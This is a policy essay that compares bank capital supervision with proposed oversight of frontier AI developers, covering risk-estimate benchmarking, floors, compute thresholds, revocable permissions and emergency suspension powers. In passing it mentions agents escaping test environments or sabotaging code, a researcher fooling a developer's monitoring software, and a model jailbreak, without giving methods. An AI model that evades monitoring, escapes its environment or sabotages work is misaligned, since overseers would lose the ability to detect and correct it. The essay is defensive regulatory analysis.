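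Common testing can also cover companies' practices. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on safety. It placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and worked with different outside testers, and gave failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades help a regulator decide whose self-assessments need the most checking. They don't measure danger, since a developer with poor tests and a weak model may pose less risk than one with excellent tests and a very capable model.

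### An outlier in invented figures

In a common-scenario exercise, a regulator might give five developers the same description of an imaginary model, including its filters, its security and how staff monitor it, then ask each developer how likely certain failures are. The figures below are invented.

| Failure in the written scenario | A | B | C | D | E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider defeats the biological filters within three months | 20% | 30% | 25% | 8% | 40% | 25% |
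| An agent escapes its test environment within a year | 10% | 6% | 12% | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| Someone steals the model within a year | 2% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Staff fail to notice an agent sabotaging their code within a year | 12% | 8% | 10% | 4% | 15% | 10% |

Developer D gives the lowest estimate on all four questions, at 32% to 40% of the median. Developers A and B are also well below the median on some questions, but above it on others. If each developer were equally likely to be lowest on each question, and the questions were independent, the chance that any one of the five would be lowest on all four would be 5 × (1/5)⁴, or 0.8%. But the questions are not independent, because a developer that trusts monitoring will give lower answers to several of them. The chance that one developer would be lowest on all four without deliberately understating its risks is therefore higher than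 0.8%.

The table gives the regulator a reason to question D's estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. D may have run similar filters for years and seen few failures. It may count filters as defeated only when they fail completely, while E counts any harmful answer. Or it may have slanted its figures. The regulator can find out which definitions the developers used by asking them, and can request D's records of how its filters have performed.

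Developer D cannot justify a lower estimate by saying that its own safeguards are better, because the scenario specifies the safeguards. In this respect, an estimate for a written scenario is like a bank's estimate of probability of default (PD). A developer's estimate for its own model is more like an estimate of loss given default (LGD), which may be low because of a real strength of the firm.

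A written scenario also has no consequences for the developer's products, so a developer might answer it honestly and still slant the assessment that governs a release. A regulator could check for this by including a scenario that closely resembles a model the developer has already assessed. If the developer gives the imaginary model a 20% chance of failure and its own model 5%, it should be able to say what difference between the models explains the gap. However, the developer might recognise its own model in the description and give a matching estimate.

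### Few firms and different definitions

With only two developers, the median lies halfway between their estimates, so the regulator cannot tell which is the outlier. Plosser and Santos had a similar difficulty, since on average only 2.4 banks reported estimates for each loan. They overcame it because the same banks appeared in different combinations on thousands of loans. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator would need many scenarios to learn as much, and experts need a long time to assess each one properly.

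The developers' current reports could not be compared in a table like the one above. Anthropic's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk as "low" and OpenAI's finding that a model is below its "critical" threshold are judgments about different things in different models. The nine banks' LGDs diverged even under the same rulebook, partly because the definition left so much open to interpretation. A regulator would therefore have to define the event, the period and the assumed safeguards before asking for a number. Developers would have to replace words such as "unlikely" with percentages, or at least with agreed ranges.

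### When everyone is too optimistic

If all five developers in the table had divided their estimates by three, D's would still be 32% to 40% of the median, so comparing the developers could not reveal the error. Shared optimism is plausible because the companies use many of the same tests, hire from one another and all want to release their models.

An outside assessor can help if it does not share the developers' assumptions. METR is only partly independent. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them without charge. METR needs this access to do its work, so it has some reason to keep the developers' goodwill. Specialists from outside the industry, such as biologists or intelligence analysts, would make different mistakes from the developers, so agreement between the two groups would be more informative.

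Comparing estimates can also create agreement where there was none. Plosser and Santos warn of a "beauty contest", a term from John Maynard Keynes's description of a newspaper competition that readers won by picking the faces most other readers would pick. Banks that expect to be compared may report what they think other banks will report. An AI developer in that position would be safest reporting the lowest risk estimate that still looks credible.

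Suppose a regulator investigates any estimate below half the median. In the table, the median estimate for a failure of the biological filters is 25%, so a developer could report 13% without being investigated. If most developers did so, the median would fall to 13%, and they could report 7% in the next round and 4% in the one after that. Estimates would then have fallen by more than four-fifths without any new evidence about the filters and without triggering an investigation.

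A regulator can slow developers' drift towards similar, low estimates by collecting the estimates at the same time and in confidence, keeping secret what triggers an investigation, and including an estimate from an assessor that gains nothing from a low figure. It should also question a sudden fall in the median, or sudden agreement, as closely as a single low estimate. Under European bank law, supervisors who correct a bank's model after a benchmarking exercise must not push banks towards a preferred method or cause herd behaviour.

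High estimates need different treatment. In the table, developer E puts the chance of a filter failure at 40%, and it may have found a weakness that the others have missed. If a high estimate brings only extra questions and bad publicity, E will start reporting 25% instead. The regulator would do better to ask E for its evidence and have the other four developers test their own filters for the same weakness.

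## Simple floors, compute thresholds and default tiers

Comparing firms' estimates cannot reveal an error they all share, and backtesting may reveal it only after years. Bank regulators therefore also use backstops, which are simple limits that apply whatever result a bank's model produces. The Basel rules contain three kinds of backstop.

- **Output floor:** a bank adds up its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once under the standardised approach. The total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standardised one.
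- **Input floors:** a bank may not feed an estimate below a set minimum into the formula. Under the final Basel III rules, the probability of default (PD) for a company must be at least 0.05%, and the loss given default (LGD) on an unsecured loan to a company at least 25%.
- **Leverage ratio:** a bank must have capital of at least 3% of its total assets, regardless of their risk weights.

### What each backstop catches

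The loan of 100 million from the earlier example needs 7.4 million in capital at a PD of 1% and 5.6 million at 0.5%. Suppose 1% is correct, the loan is the bank's whole book, and the loan's standardised risk weight is 100%. The output floor then sets risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 million, so the bank must hold at least 8% of that, or 5.8 million, in capital.

| Backstop | Capital at a PD of 1% | Capital at a PD of 0.5% | Saving from the lower PD |
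|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 million | 5.6 million | 1.8 million |
| Input floors | 7.4 million | 5.6 million | 1.8 million |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | 7.4 million | 5.6 million | 1.8 million |
| Output floor of 72.5% | 7.4 million | 5.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Output floor of 100% | 8.0 million | 8.0 million | 0 |

A bank that halves its PD estimate still saves 1.6 million of the 7.4 million it should hold. The output floor matters more when the understatement is large. At a PD of 0.05%, the lowest the input floor permits, the formula alone would require only 1.6 million, but the output floor keeps the requirement at 5.8 million. The output floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, but doesn't eliminate the gain.

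The input floors stop only extreme figures. In the German study by Behn and colleagues, the PDs that most understated the risk still averaged 0.06%, which is above the floor. The leverage ratio also requires more capital than the 8% rule only when a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%, ignoring that the ratio counts a narrower kind of capital.

Because the output floor applies to the bank's total, a bank that models some loans carefully can understate the risk of others and still stay above the floor. Suppose the same bank has a second loan of 100 million with a weight of 100% under both methods. With the understated PD on the first loan, the bank's modelled total is 169.6 million. This is above the floor of 145 million, so the bank saves the full 1.8 million again.

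The floor also has a drawback where it binds. In the example, the requirement stops falling once the PD is below about 0.55%, so a loan to the soundest borrower requires as much capital as a loan to a somewhat weaker one that pays more interest. Basel I had the same flaw. Raising the floor to 100% removes any gain from a low estimate, but then the model can only increase the bank's requirement, so the bank has no reason to seek approval for it.

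### The case for simple rules, and the industry's reply

Haldane and Madouros (2012), both at the Bank of England, wanted regulators to go much further. In *The dog and the frisbee*, they argued that regulators of a complex financial system would do better with a few rules of thumb, just as a dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations of motion.

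Their reason is that a model with many parameters and a short record tends to fit the noise in that record, and then predicts badly. They estimated that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters, while a typical credit-risk model drew on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle. They cite an investment study in which a sophisticated strategy needed more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split between all the assets.

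Haldane and Madouros tested the idea on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Thirty-seven of them later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, these 37 banks' risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

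The result reversed among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros say that risk-weighted rules may work better for simple banks, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning sign because American banks already had to meet one and could do so while buying riskier assets. The second explanation weakens the evidence from the large banks, because a simple measure may stop predicting well once firms have a reason to manage it, and no international rule yet required those banks to meet a leverage ratio.

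They accepted that objection and proposed giving both ratios equal standing, so that a bank evading one would still be constrained by the other. They also thought 3% was far too low. A ratio of about 4% would have best separated failing banks from surviving ones, and the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to be safe in that crisis. At 7%, the example loan would require 7 million of capital, close to the correct figure.

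They considered floors on model outputs useful but insufficient, because a floor leaves the underlying models in place. They preferred to remove internal models from the capital rules and rely on fewer, more experienced supervisors. Rehm writes in *U.K.'s Haldane* that many readers picked out only the parts of the speech that suited them, and that Haldane was offering banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reform.

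The industry replies that restricting capital models would weaken risk management inside banks. A Risk.net editorial, *Reining in capital models is bad for risk management*, says regulators want banks to keep modelling their risks but stop using the results for capital, to which banks answer "Why bother?". If banks stop modelling and follow the regulator's minimum, the editorial argues, the world will become more dangerous while looking safer. This is a fair warning about a 100% floor, but it also concedes that some banks would model their risks only to get a lower requirement. Thomas Hoenig of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the American deposit insurer, distrusted such banks' models. He called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach "usually gamed pretty easily" when the Basel Committee proposed curbs on it in 2016, as *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*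 reported.

Britain's building societies, which lend mainly on homes, told the Bank of England that the leverage ratio should be a cross-check on risk-weighted capital, supplemented by judgement, rather than a parallel set of requirements (Building Societies Association, *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*). A lender with safe mortgages needs more capital under the leverage ratio than under the risk-weighted rules, so it can replace some of those mortgages with riskier loans without needing more capital.

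### Where the output floor stands in late 2026

Most of Basel III has applied in the EU since 1 January 2025, with some transitional provisions, according to Mondaq's *Finansregulatorisk*. The output floor rises in steps, from 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, it would require 4.4 million for the example loan, so it would not catch the understated PD.

One of the transitional reliefs weakens the floor by making it depend on the bank's own estimate of PD, which the floor is supposed to guard against. Until the end of 2032, a bank may count a company without a credit rating at 65% instead of 100% when it calculates the floor, provided that it estimates the company's PD at no more than 0.5%. A bank that reports 0.5% for the example loan qualifies. Its floor then drops from 5.8 million to 3.8 million, even when the full 72.5% applies, and the bank saves the whole 1.8 million.

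Banks and some supervisors want to keep such reliefs. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that making the transitional relief permanent would cut banks' requirements in 2033 by more than any other option under discussion. France's supervisor has asked for permanent changes, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts have resisted, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). The European Commission plans to propose a wider package of banking laws in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Bruxelas prepara “pacote legislativo abrangente” para reforçar banca europeia* (ECO, 2026). Valdis Dombrovskis, a Commission vice-president, has promised not to "lower the bar" but wants the standards to fit Europe's circumstances (*EU finance ministers eye banking overhaul as €11.2b costs expose inefficiencies*, The Brussels Times).

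The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's final rules, published in January 2026, introduce the floor at the start of 2027 and raise it to 72.5% by 2030.

The United States has a stricter floor. Its largest banks calculate their requirement under both the standardised approach and their own models, and must meet the higher result, which amounts to an output floor of 100% (Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*). In March 2026 the regulators proposed replacing this with a single calculation and no output floor (Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026)). The proposal also ends the use of internal models for credit risk, so a floor would serve no purpose for lending. Banks could still model market risk, however, and Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* warns that the lack of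 a floor there may lead other countries to relax their own rules. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe’s next chore*, says the American decision leaves the EU with difficult choices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), *Bowman*).

Haldane and Madouros wanted capital rules to be both simple and strict, but the American proposal would make them simpler and more lenient for the largest banks. It replaces the models with a table and would reduce the core capital required of those banks by up to 4.8%, according to an estimate that Holland & Knight report.

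### Choosing the riskiest asset in a category

Every table puts different assets into the same category, and a firm can look for the riskiest asset that the category allows. *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives* (Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos, 2018) studies this behaviour where capital requirements depend on credit ratings. A rating mainly reflects how much lenders can expect to lose on average, and does not fully reflect whether the borrower is likely to default in a recession, when many others default too. Investors demand more interest for the risk of losses in a recession, so among loans with the same rating, those that pay the most interest tend to be the most exposed to the economy.

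The IRB formula can show how much this matters. Two types of company could both have a PD of 1% but differ in how closely their assets are correlated with the economy, at 10% for the first type and 30% for the second. In the very bad year, about 8% of the first type would default and about 22% of the second. But the formula calculates the correlation from the PD, so it would assign both types the same correlation and require the same capital.

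Iannotta and colleagues examined the shares that 165 American banks held in syndicated loans. Among loans with the same rating, banks with less capital tended to choose those that paid more interest and were more exposed to the economy. In a smaller sample of banks with traded shares, those whose owners had less future profit to lose from a failure held assets that were riskier in the same sense. The paper also cites research finding that insurers bought 82% of the highest-paying quarter of new bonds in the top regulatory class and 75% of the lowest-paying quarter.

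The banks with the least capital collect the assets most likely to fail together. This does more damage than random errors in the ratings would, since random errors would partly cancel out across a bank's loans. Finer categories would not fix the problem if they still measured only the average loss. The regulator has to either measure the risk that firms are exploiting or restrict it directly.

### Who is covered, and what applies by default

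AI laws also use simple numbers, but mostly to determine which models or developers they cover. One such number is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which the law applies. It is 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in the Californian and New York laws. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, whereas dangerous capabilities may become apparent only when the model is tested.

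Compute thresholds are often combined with tests of company size. In California, the heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such tests spare small companies the paperwork. The spending test matters because a well-funded laboratory could train a highly capable model before selling anything, though a company that spent $900 million on research and earned nothing would still fall below both limits.

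These numbers resemble the size categories in American banking rules that determine which banks must use a given method of calculating capital. None of the numbers corresponds to a standardised approach, which sets how much capital a bank needs for each asset. An AI developer above the threshold mostly has to write a safety framework and follow it, so its own assessment still determines which safeguards its model gets.

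A default capability tier would be the real equivalent of the simple floor in bank regulation. The regulator would assume that every covered model has certain dangerous capabilities and prescribe safeguards for them. It might, for example, treat each new model as able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and require filters, security and monitoring to match. A developer could use lighter safeguards only after it submitted evidence that the model lacked the capability and outside examiners confirmed it.

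Under a rule based on its own assessment, a developer could argue for the lowest of METR's three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a default tier, an inconclusive measurement would leave the safeguards in place. Anthropic took this approach voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) provides part of the argument for such a rule. It defines frontier models as those that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown that they do, and advises regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models qualifies. The EU AI Act goes partway by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and letting the developer try to prove otherwise. But the presumption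 only determines whether the extra duties apply, and a developer that accepts them still chooses its own safeguards.

A default tier would have the same weakness that Iannotta and colleagues found in ratings. If the tier depended only on tests of biological knowledge, a developer could stay in it however much it improved its model's autonomous hacking. The regulator would need a separate test for each kind of danger, and it could only require tests for dangers it already knew about.

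### How a compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later (10^26 ÷ 3²). A model with that capability would then be far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

The threefold rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed at a fourfold fall each year in an essay of January 2025. The consequences differ by years:

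| Rate of improvement | Fall per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Example above | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, fast end | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

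Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall at a different rate. Both estimates also predate the models of 2026.

A fixed compute threshold can be both too broad and too narrow. As computing power becomes cheaper, more companies cross 10^26 operations, including some whose models are well behind the leaders and pose little danger. A skilled developer may also reach a dangerous capability with less compute, and may deliberately stay below the threshold, because a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations avoids every duty that begins at 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute only as an initial way to identify frontier models, and wanted later definitions to account for better data and algorithms.

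Regularly lowering the compute threshold would offset efficiency gains but cover even more harmless models. The European Commission has more flexibility because it can both adjust the threshold and designate individual models below it. Designating a model requires officials to notice it, which is hardest when a company uses it only internally.

### A floor for AI developers

Even with a default tier, a developer could obtain lighter safeguards through a mistaken or slanted assessment that examiners failed to catch. A floor would limit how much lighter those safeguards could be by making some protections compulsory for every covered model, however favourable the developer's assessment. Three protections are plausible candidates for the floor.

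- **Security:** a minimum standard for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its filters.
- **Testing time:** a minimum number of weeks in which outside testers can examine the unfiltered model before the developer releases it or puts it to wide internal use.
- **Monitoring:** complete logs of what the developer's agents do, with someone outside the team that runs them responsible for reviewing alarms.

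Bank capital is measured in a common unit, so a bank can offset a low figure in one portfolio with a high one in another. Weeks of testing and strength of security cannot be added together, so an AI floor would work more like the input floors, with a separate minimum for each protection. A developer could not offer more testing in return for weaker security.

Setting each floor involves the same trade-off as choosing between 72.5% and 100%. If the floor were as demanding as the default tier, a developer would gain nothing from showing that its model was safer. It would probably still test the model, because it needs to know what it is selling, but it would have less reason to study the dangers closely. If the floor were very low, it would affect only developers that do almost nothing.

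The best protections to make compulsory are those that a developer cannot make up for later. A developer can tighten its filters a week after release, but it cannot recover stolen weights. Minimum security requirements should therefore be high even for models that seem harmless, especially since better methods of using a model may later reveal capabilities that the first tests missed. A minimum testing period is a heavier burden because it delays the release, though a uniform minimum would at least delay all the covered companies alike.

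Developers can easily meet the wording of a minimum-effort rule without achieving its purpose. A developer could give testers six weeks but almost no access, or install monitoring that does not work. METR's researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, yet a rule that only required such software would have counted Anthropic as compliant. The floor should instead require a result, such as detecting a set share of the attacks that outside testers stage. The testers should vary the attacks so that developers cannot prepare for a known list.

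Anderljung and colleagues propose that several groups set safety standards together and that a supervisory authority or licensing system have the power to enforce them. Their minimum standards include a thorough risk assessment, outside scrutiny, release rules that follow from the assessed risk, and renewed assessment when new information appears. Most of these require only assessment, and because the release rules depend on the assessed risk, a favourable assessment could still reduce the safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to add fixed protections itself. The paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Setting standards requires their technical knowledge, but their employers would have to pay for a high minimum.

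A floor written into one country's law would also be less secure than one agreed among several countries. The Basel Committee agreed on a 72.5% floor in 2017, and nine years later the EU is still phasing it in and debating permanent exceptions, partly because the United States has taken a different approach. AI has no equivalent committee. If one government required eight weeks of outside testing and another required none, developers in the first country could make the same argument about competition that European banks make now. They could cite a two-month delay, whereas the banks cite a fraction of a percentage point in capital.

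## Permission that is partial and can be withdrawn

Floors and default tiers limit what a firm can gain from a low risk estimate. Bank supervisors can also withdraw permission to use the estimate. They grant permission in small parts, so they can withdraw one part without affecting the others.

### What a bank's permission covers

In the European Union, a bank gets permission to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for a named rating system and a named class of borrowers. It may model its loans to large companies but take the risk weights for loans to small ones from the regulator's table. Under the revised Basel rules, supervisors approve models for trading desk by desk. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% value-at-risk (VaR) more than 12 times in a year must move to the standardised approach, while the bank's other desks keep their models.

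That automatic rule catches only very bad models. A model with three times the stated rate of breaches would exceed 12 in only about 4% of years. Supervisors therefore also need discretion. European law requires them to review each permission at least every three years. If they find serious faults, they can demand extra capital, raise the multiplier on a trading model, limit a model to the portfolios where it still works, or revoke the permission.

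A bank also needs fresh approval for material changes to a model. Under European rules, these include any change that cuts risk-weighted assets by 15% or more for the loans the model covers. Halving the probability of default (PD) in the earlier example, from 1% to 0.5%, would cut risk-weighted assets by about 25% and so need approval. An increase of the same size would not trigger this test, because supervisors worry mainly about changes that lower the bank's capital requirement. For the same reason, a bank may not abandon an approved model merely because the regulator's table now requires less capital.

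### A withdrawal in Australia

In January 2004, National Australia Bank, one of the country's largest, disclosed that traders on its currency options desk had hidden losses behind false transactions. The losses came to 360 million Australian dollars. The bank's supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), had warned it a year earlier about weaknesses in its market-risk controls. When APRA investigated, it found that the desk had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits and that managers had not acted on the warnings.

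In March 2004, APRA withdrew the bank's permission to use its own model to calculate its market-risk capital, so the bank had to use the standardised method. APRA also raised the bank's required capital ratio to 10%. It kept the currency options desk closed to corporate customers and to trading on the bank's own account until the bank repaired its controls. The bank's branches, mortgages and payments continued as before.

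Supervisors rarely withdraw permission outright. The European Central Bank's review of approved models, which ended in 2021, recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies at 65 banks, but the ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models once they had corrected them. It set deadlines for the corrections and often required extra capital in the meantime. As a result of the review, the risk-weighted assets calculated with the examined models rose by about 275 billion euros, or 12%.

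### Why banks believe the threat

A supervisor can carry out a threat to withdraw permission for a model because the bank can switch to the regulator's table and stay open. In the example of the 100 million loan with a PD of 0.5%, the borrower would keep the loan, but the bank's capital requirement would rise from 5.6 million to 8 million. If capital costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra 2.4 million would cost it 120,000 a year, which is enough to make it maintain its model.

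The output floor makes the threat to withdraw permission more credible. With a floor of 72.5%, losing permission for every model at once would raise a bank's risk-weighted assets by at most 38%. Without a floor, a bank with very low estimates and little spare capital might fall below its legal minimum the day it lost its models, and a supervisor might hesitate to withdraw permission for fear of causing a collapse.

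### An AI permission, piece by piece

For AI, the equivalent permission would let a developer's own assessment replace the default tier of safeguards. The developer would apply for reliance on its assessment of a single risk in a single use, and the regulator would name the evidence it needs, the events that end the permission and the safeguards that return when it ends. Three such permissions might look like this:

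| Permission | Evidence required | Event that ends it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk, public release | Outside biologists repeat the tests on the unfiltered model | Someone finds a jailbreak that works on a listed set of dangerous tasks | The model refuses detailed laboratory questions except from vetted users |
| Cyber risk, public release | Government testers reproduce the developer's results | The model gets further into a simulated network than the developer reported | Only vetted defenders can use the model for security work |
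| Loss of control, internal use | Outsiders attack the monitoring, and it detects a set share of the attacks | An agent leaves its test environment, or logs are missing for a set share of runs | Agents work without internet access, and staff approve consequential actions |

Permission to use a model internally should not extend to releasing it publicly, or vice versa. Inside the company, the model may run without filters and its agents may have access to valuable systems, but the only users are a small group of staff known to the developer. The public gets a filtered model, but anyone can try to bypass the filters.

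Each permission would cover one model family (the versions built on the same original training run) for a fixed time, such as six months. The developer would need fresh approval for any update that loosens a safeguard or raises a dangerous-capability score by more than a set amount. When the permission expired, the default tier would apply again unless the developer had renewed its evidence, so the regulator would not have to prove that an old assessment had become unreliable.

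A failed cyber assessment would normally leave the biological permission in place. But if the developer had concealed a test result, the regulator would have reason to end all of its permissions, because they all depend on honest reporting. Before it gets any permission, the developer should also have to show that it can switch to the fallback within a day. An untested fallback might fail when the regulator needed it, or disrupt customers so badly that the regulator would not use it.

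This threat is more believable than a threat to close the product, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose testers find a weakness that adds 20 million a day in expected harm. Stricter filters would remove the danger and cost the developer and its customers 5 million a day, while closing the product would cost them 100 million a day. A sensible regulator would impose the filters rather than close the product, and the developer knows this. If the expected harm were 200 million a day and filters could not reduce it, closure would be the right response. The regulator therefore needs the power to halt a model, but it cannot rely on that power for ordinary faults.

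### The suspension of June 2026

The American government has already forced one developer to withdraw its most advanced models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. As Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains, Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

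The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique exposing a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the letter before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such assessments.

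The department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, by which officials can tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful for two reasons:

- The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a set list of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere.
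- Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code.

The government could reply that a foreign company might send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay doubts that this argument would succeed, because the same rules do not treat handing over a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A user of the models challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the suspension ended a week later.

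The government lifted the controls in stages. In late June, it let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the letter. Fable 5 returned to the general public, but Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

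*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, gives the best case for the order. If officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical question later. This is a good argument for a fast temporary power, but it does not justify leaving the company to guess what the fault was or what would end the suspension. APRA had told National Australia Bank both. Unstated conditions also make it hard to tell a safety measure from a political one. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Nothing public shows that this dispute caused the June order, but a written finding would have made it easier to test whether it did.

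### Legal powers to halt a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can examine a model, open a dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The United States has no comparable law, only the FRONTIER bill and Anthropic's draft.

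| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What they must find | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | A present or impending risk of a catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe |
| When a court can review the case | After the decision | After a final order | Before any order |

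Both American texts set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. They differ mainly in who has to act first. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and without notice if the danger left no time. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to show that the evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

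These orders could be as narrow as a bank supervisor's. The Secretary could restrict a model for certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. Each order would have to state what would end it and describe any fix that could remove the danger. In June, such an order might have barred Fable 5 from security work until Anthropic had fixed a named weakness. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims, so a suspension as short as June's could end before any judge considered the evidence.

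Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge while the danger continued. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, because the draft also bars every other federal body from suspending one. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which applies even to the President. That clause would probably rule out another order like June's if the reason was an imminent catastrophe, but the Act gives the Secretary a quick way to act instead, while Anthropic's draft requires a court case.

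The draft is also narrower than the policy Anthropic based it on. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to worldwide revenue. A significant risk need not be imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said on 18 October that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and clarify how the government could block a model, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). In November, the law firm Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft.

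Even the FRONTIER Act would give officials less room to act early than bank supervisors have. APRA could withdraw its approval of a model because the bank's controls were poor, without showing that the bank was about to fail. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's one revocable permission like those in banking is held by the outside assessor, not the developer. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, and the government would have to revoke the organisation's licence if, for example, the organisation lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete.

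Lau and colleagues describe how Lori Trahan's revision changes the bill's treatment of state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors. They mention no changes to the emergency orders.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

A regulator cannot recall model weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier and was working alone, and a regulator could hardly find every such person. Publishing weights should require a separate permission, with stronger evidence than is needed for a release through the developer's own servers, because the regulator has no fallback to impose if the developer's assessment proves wrong.

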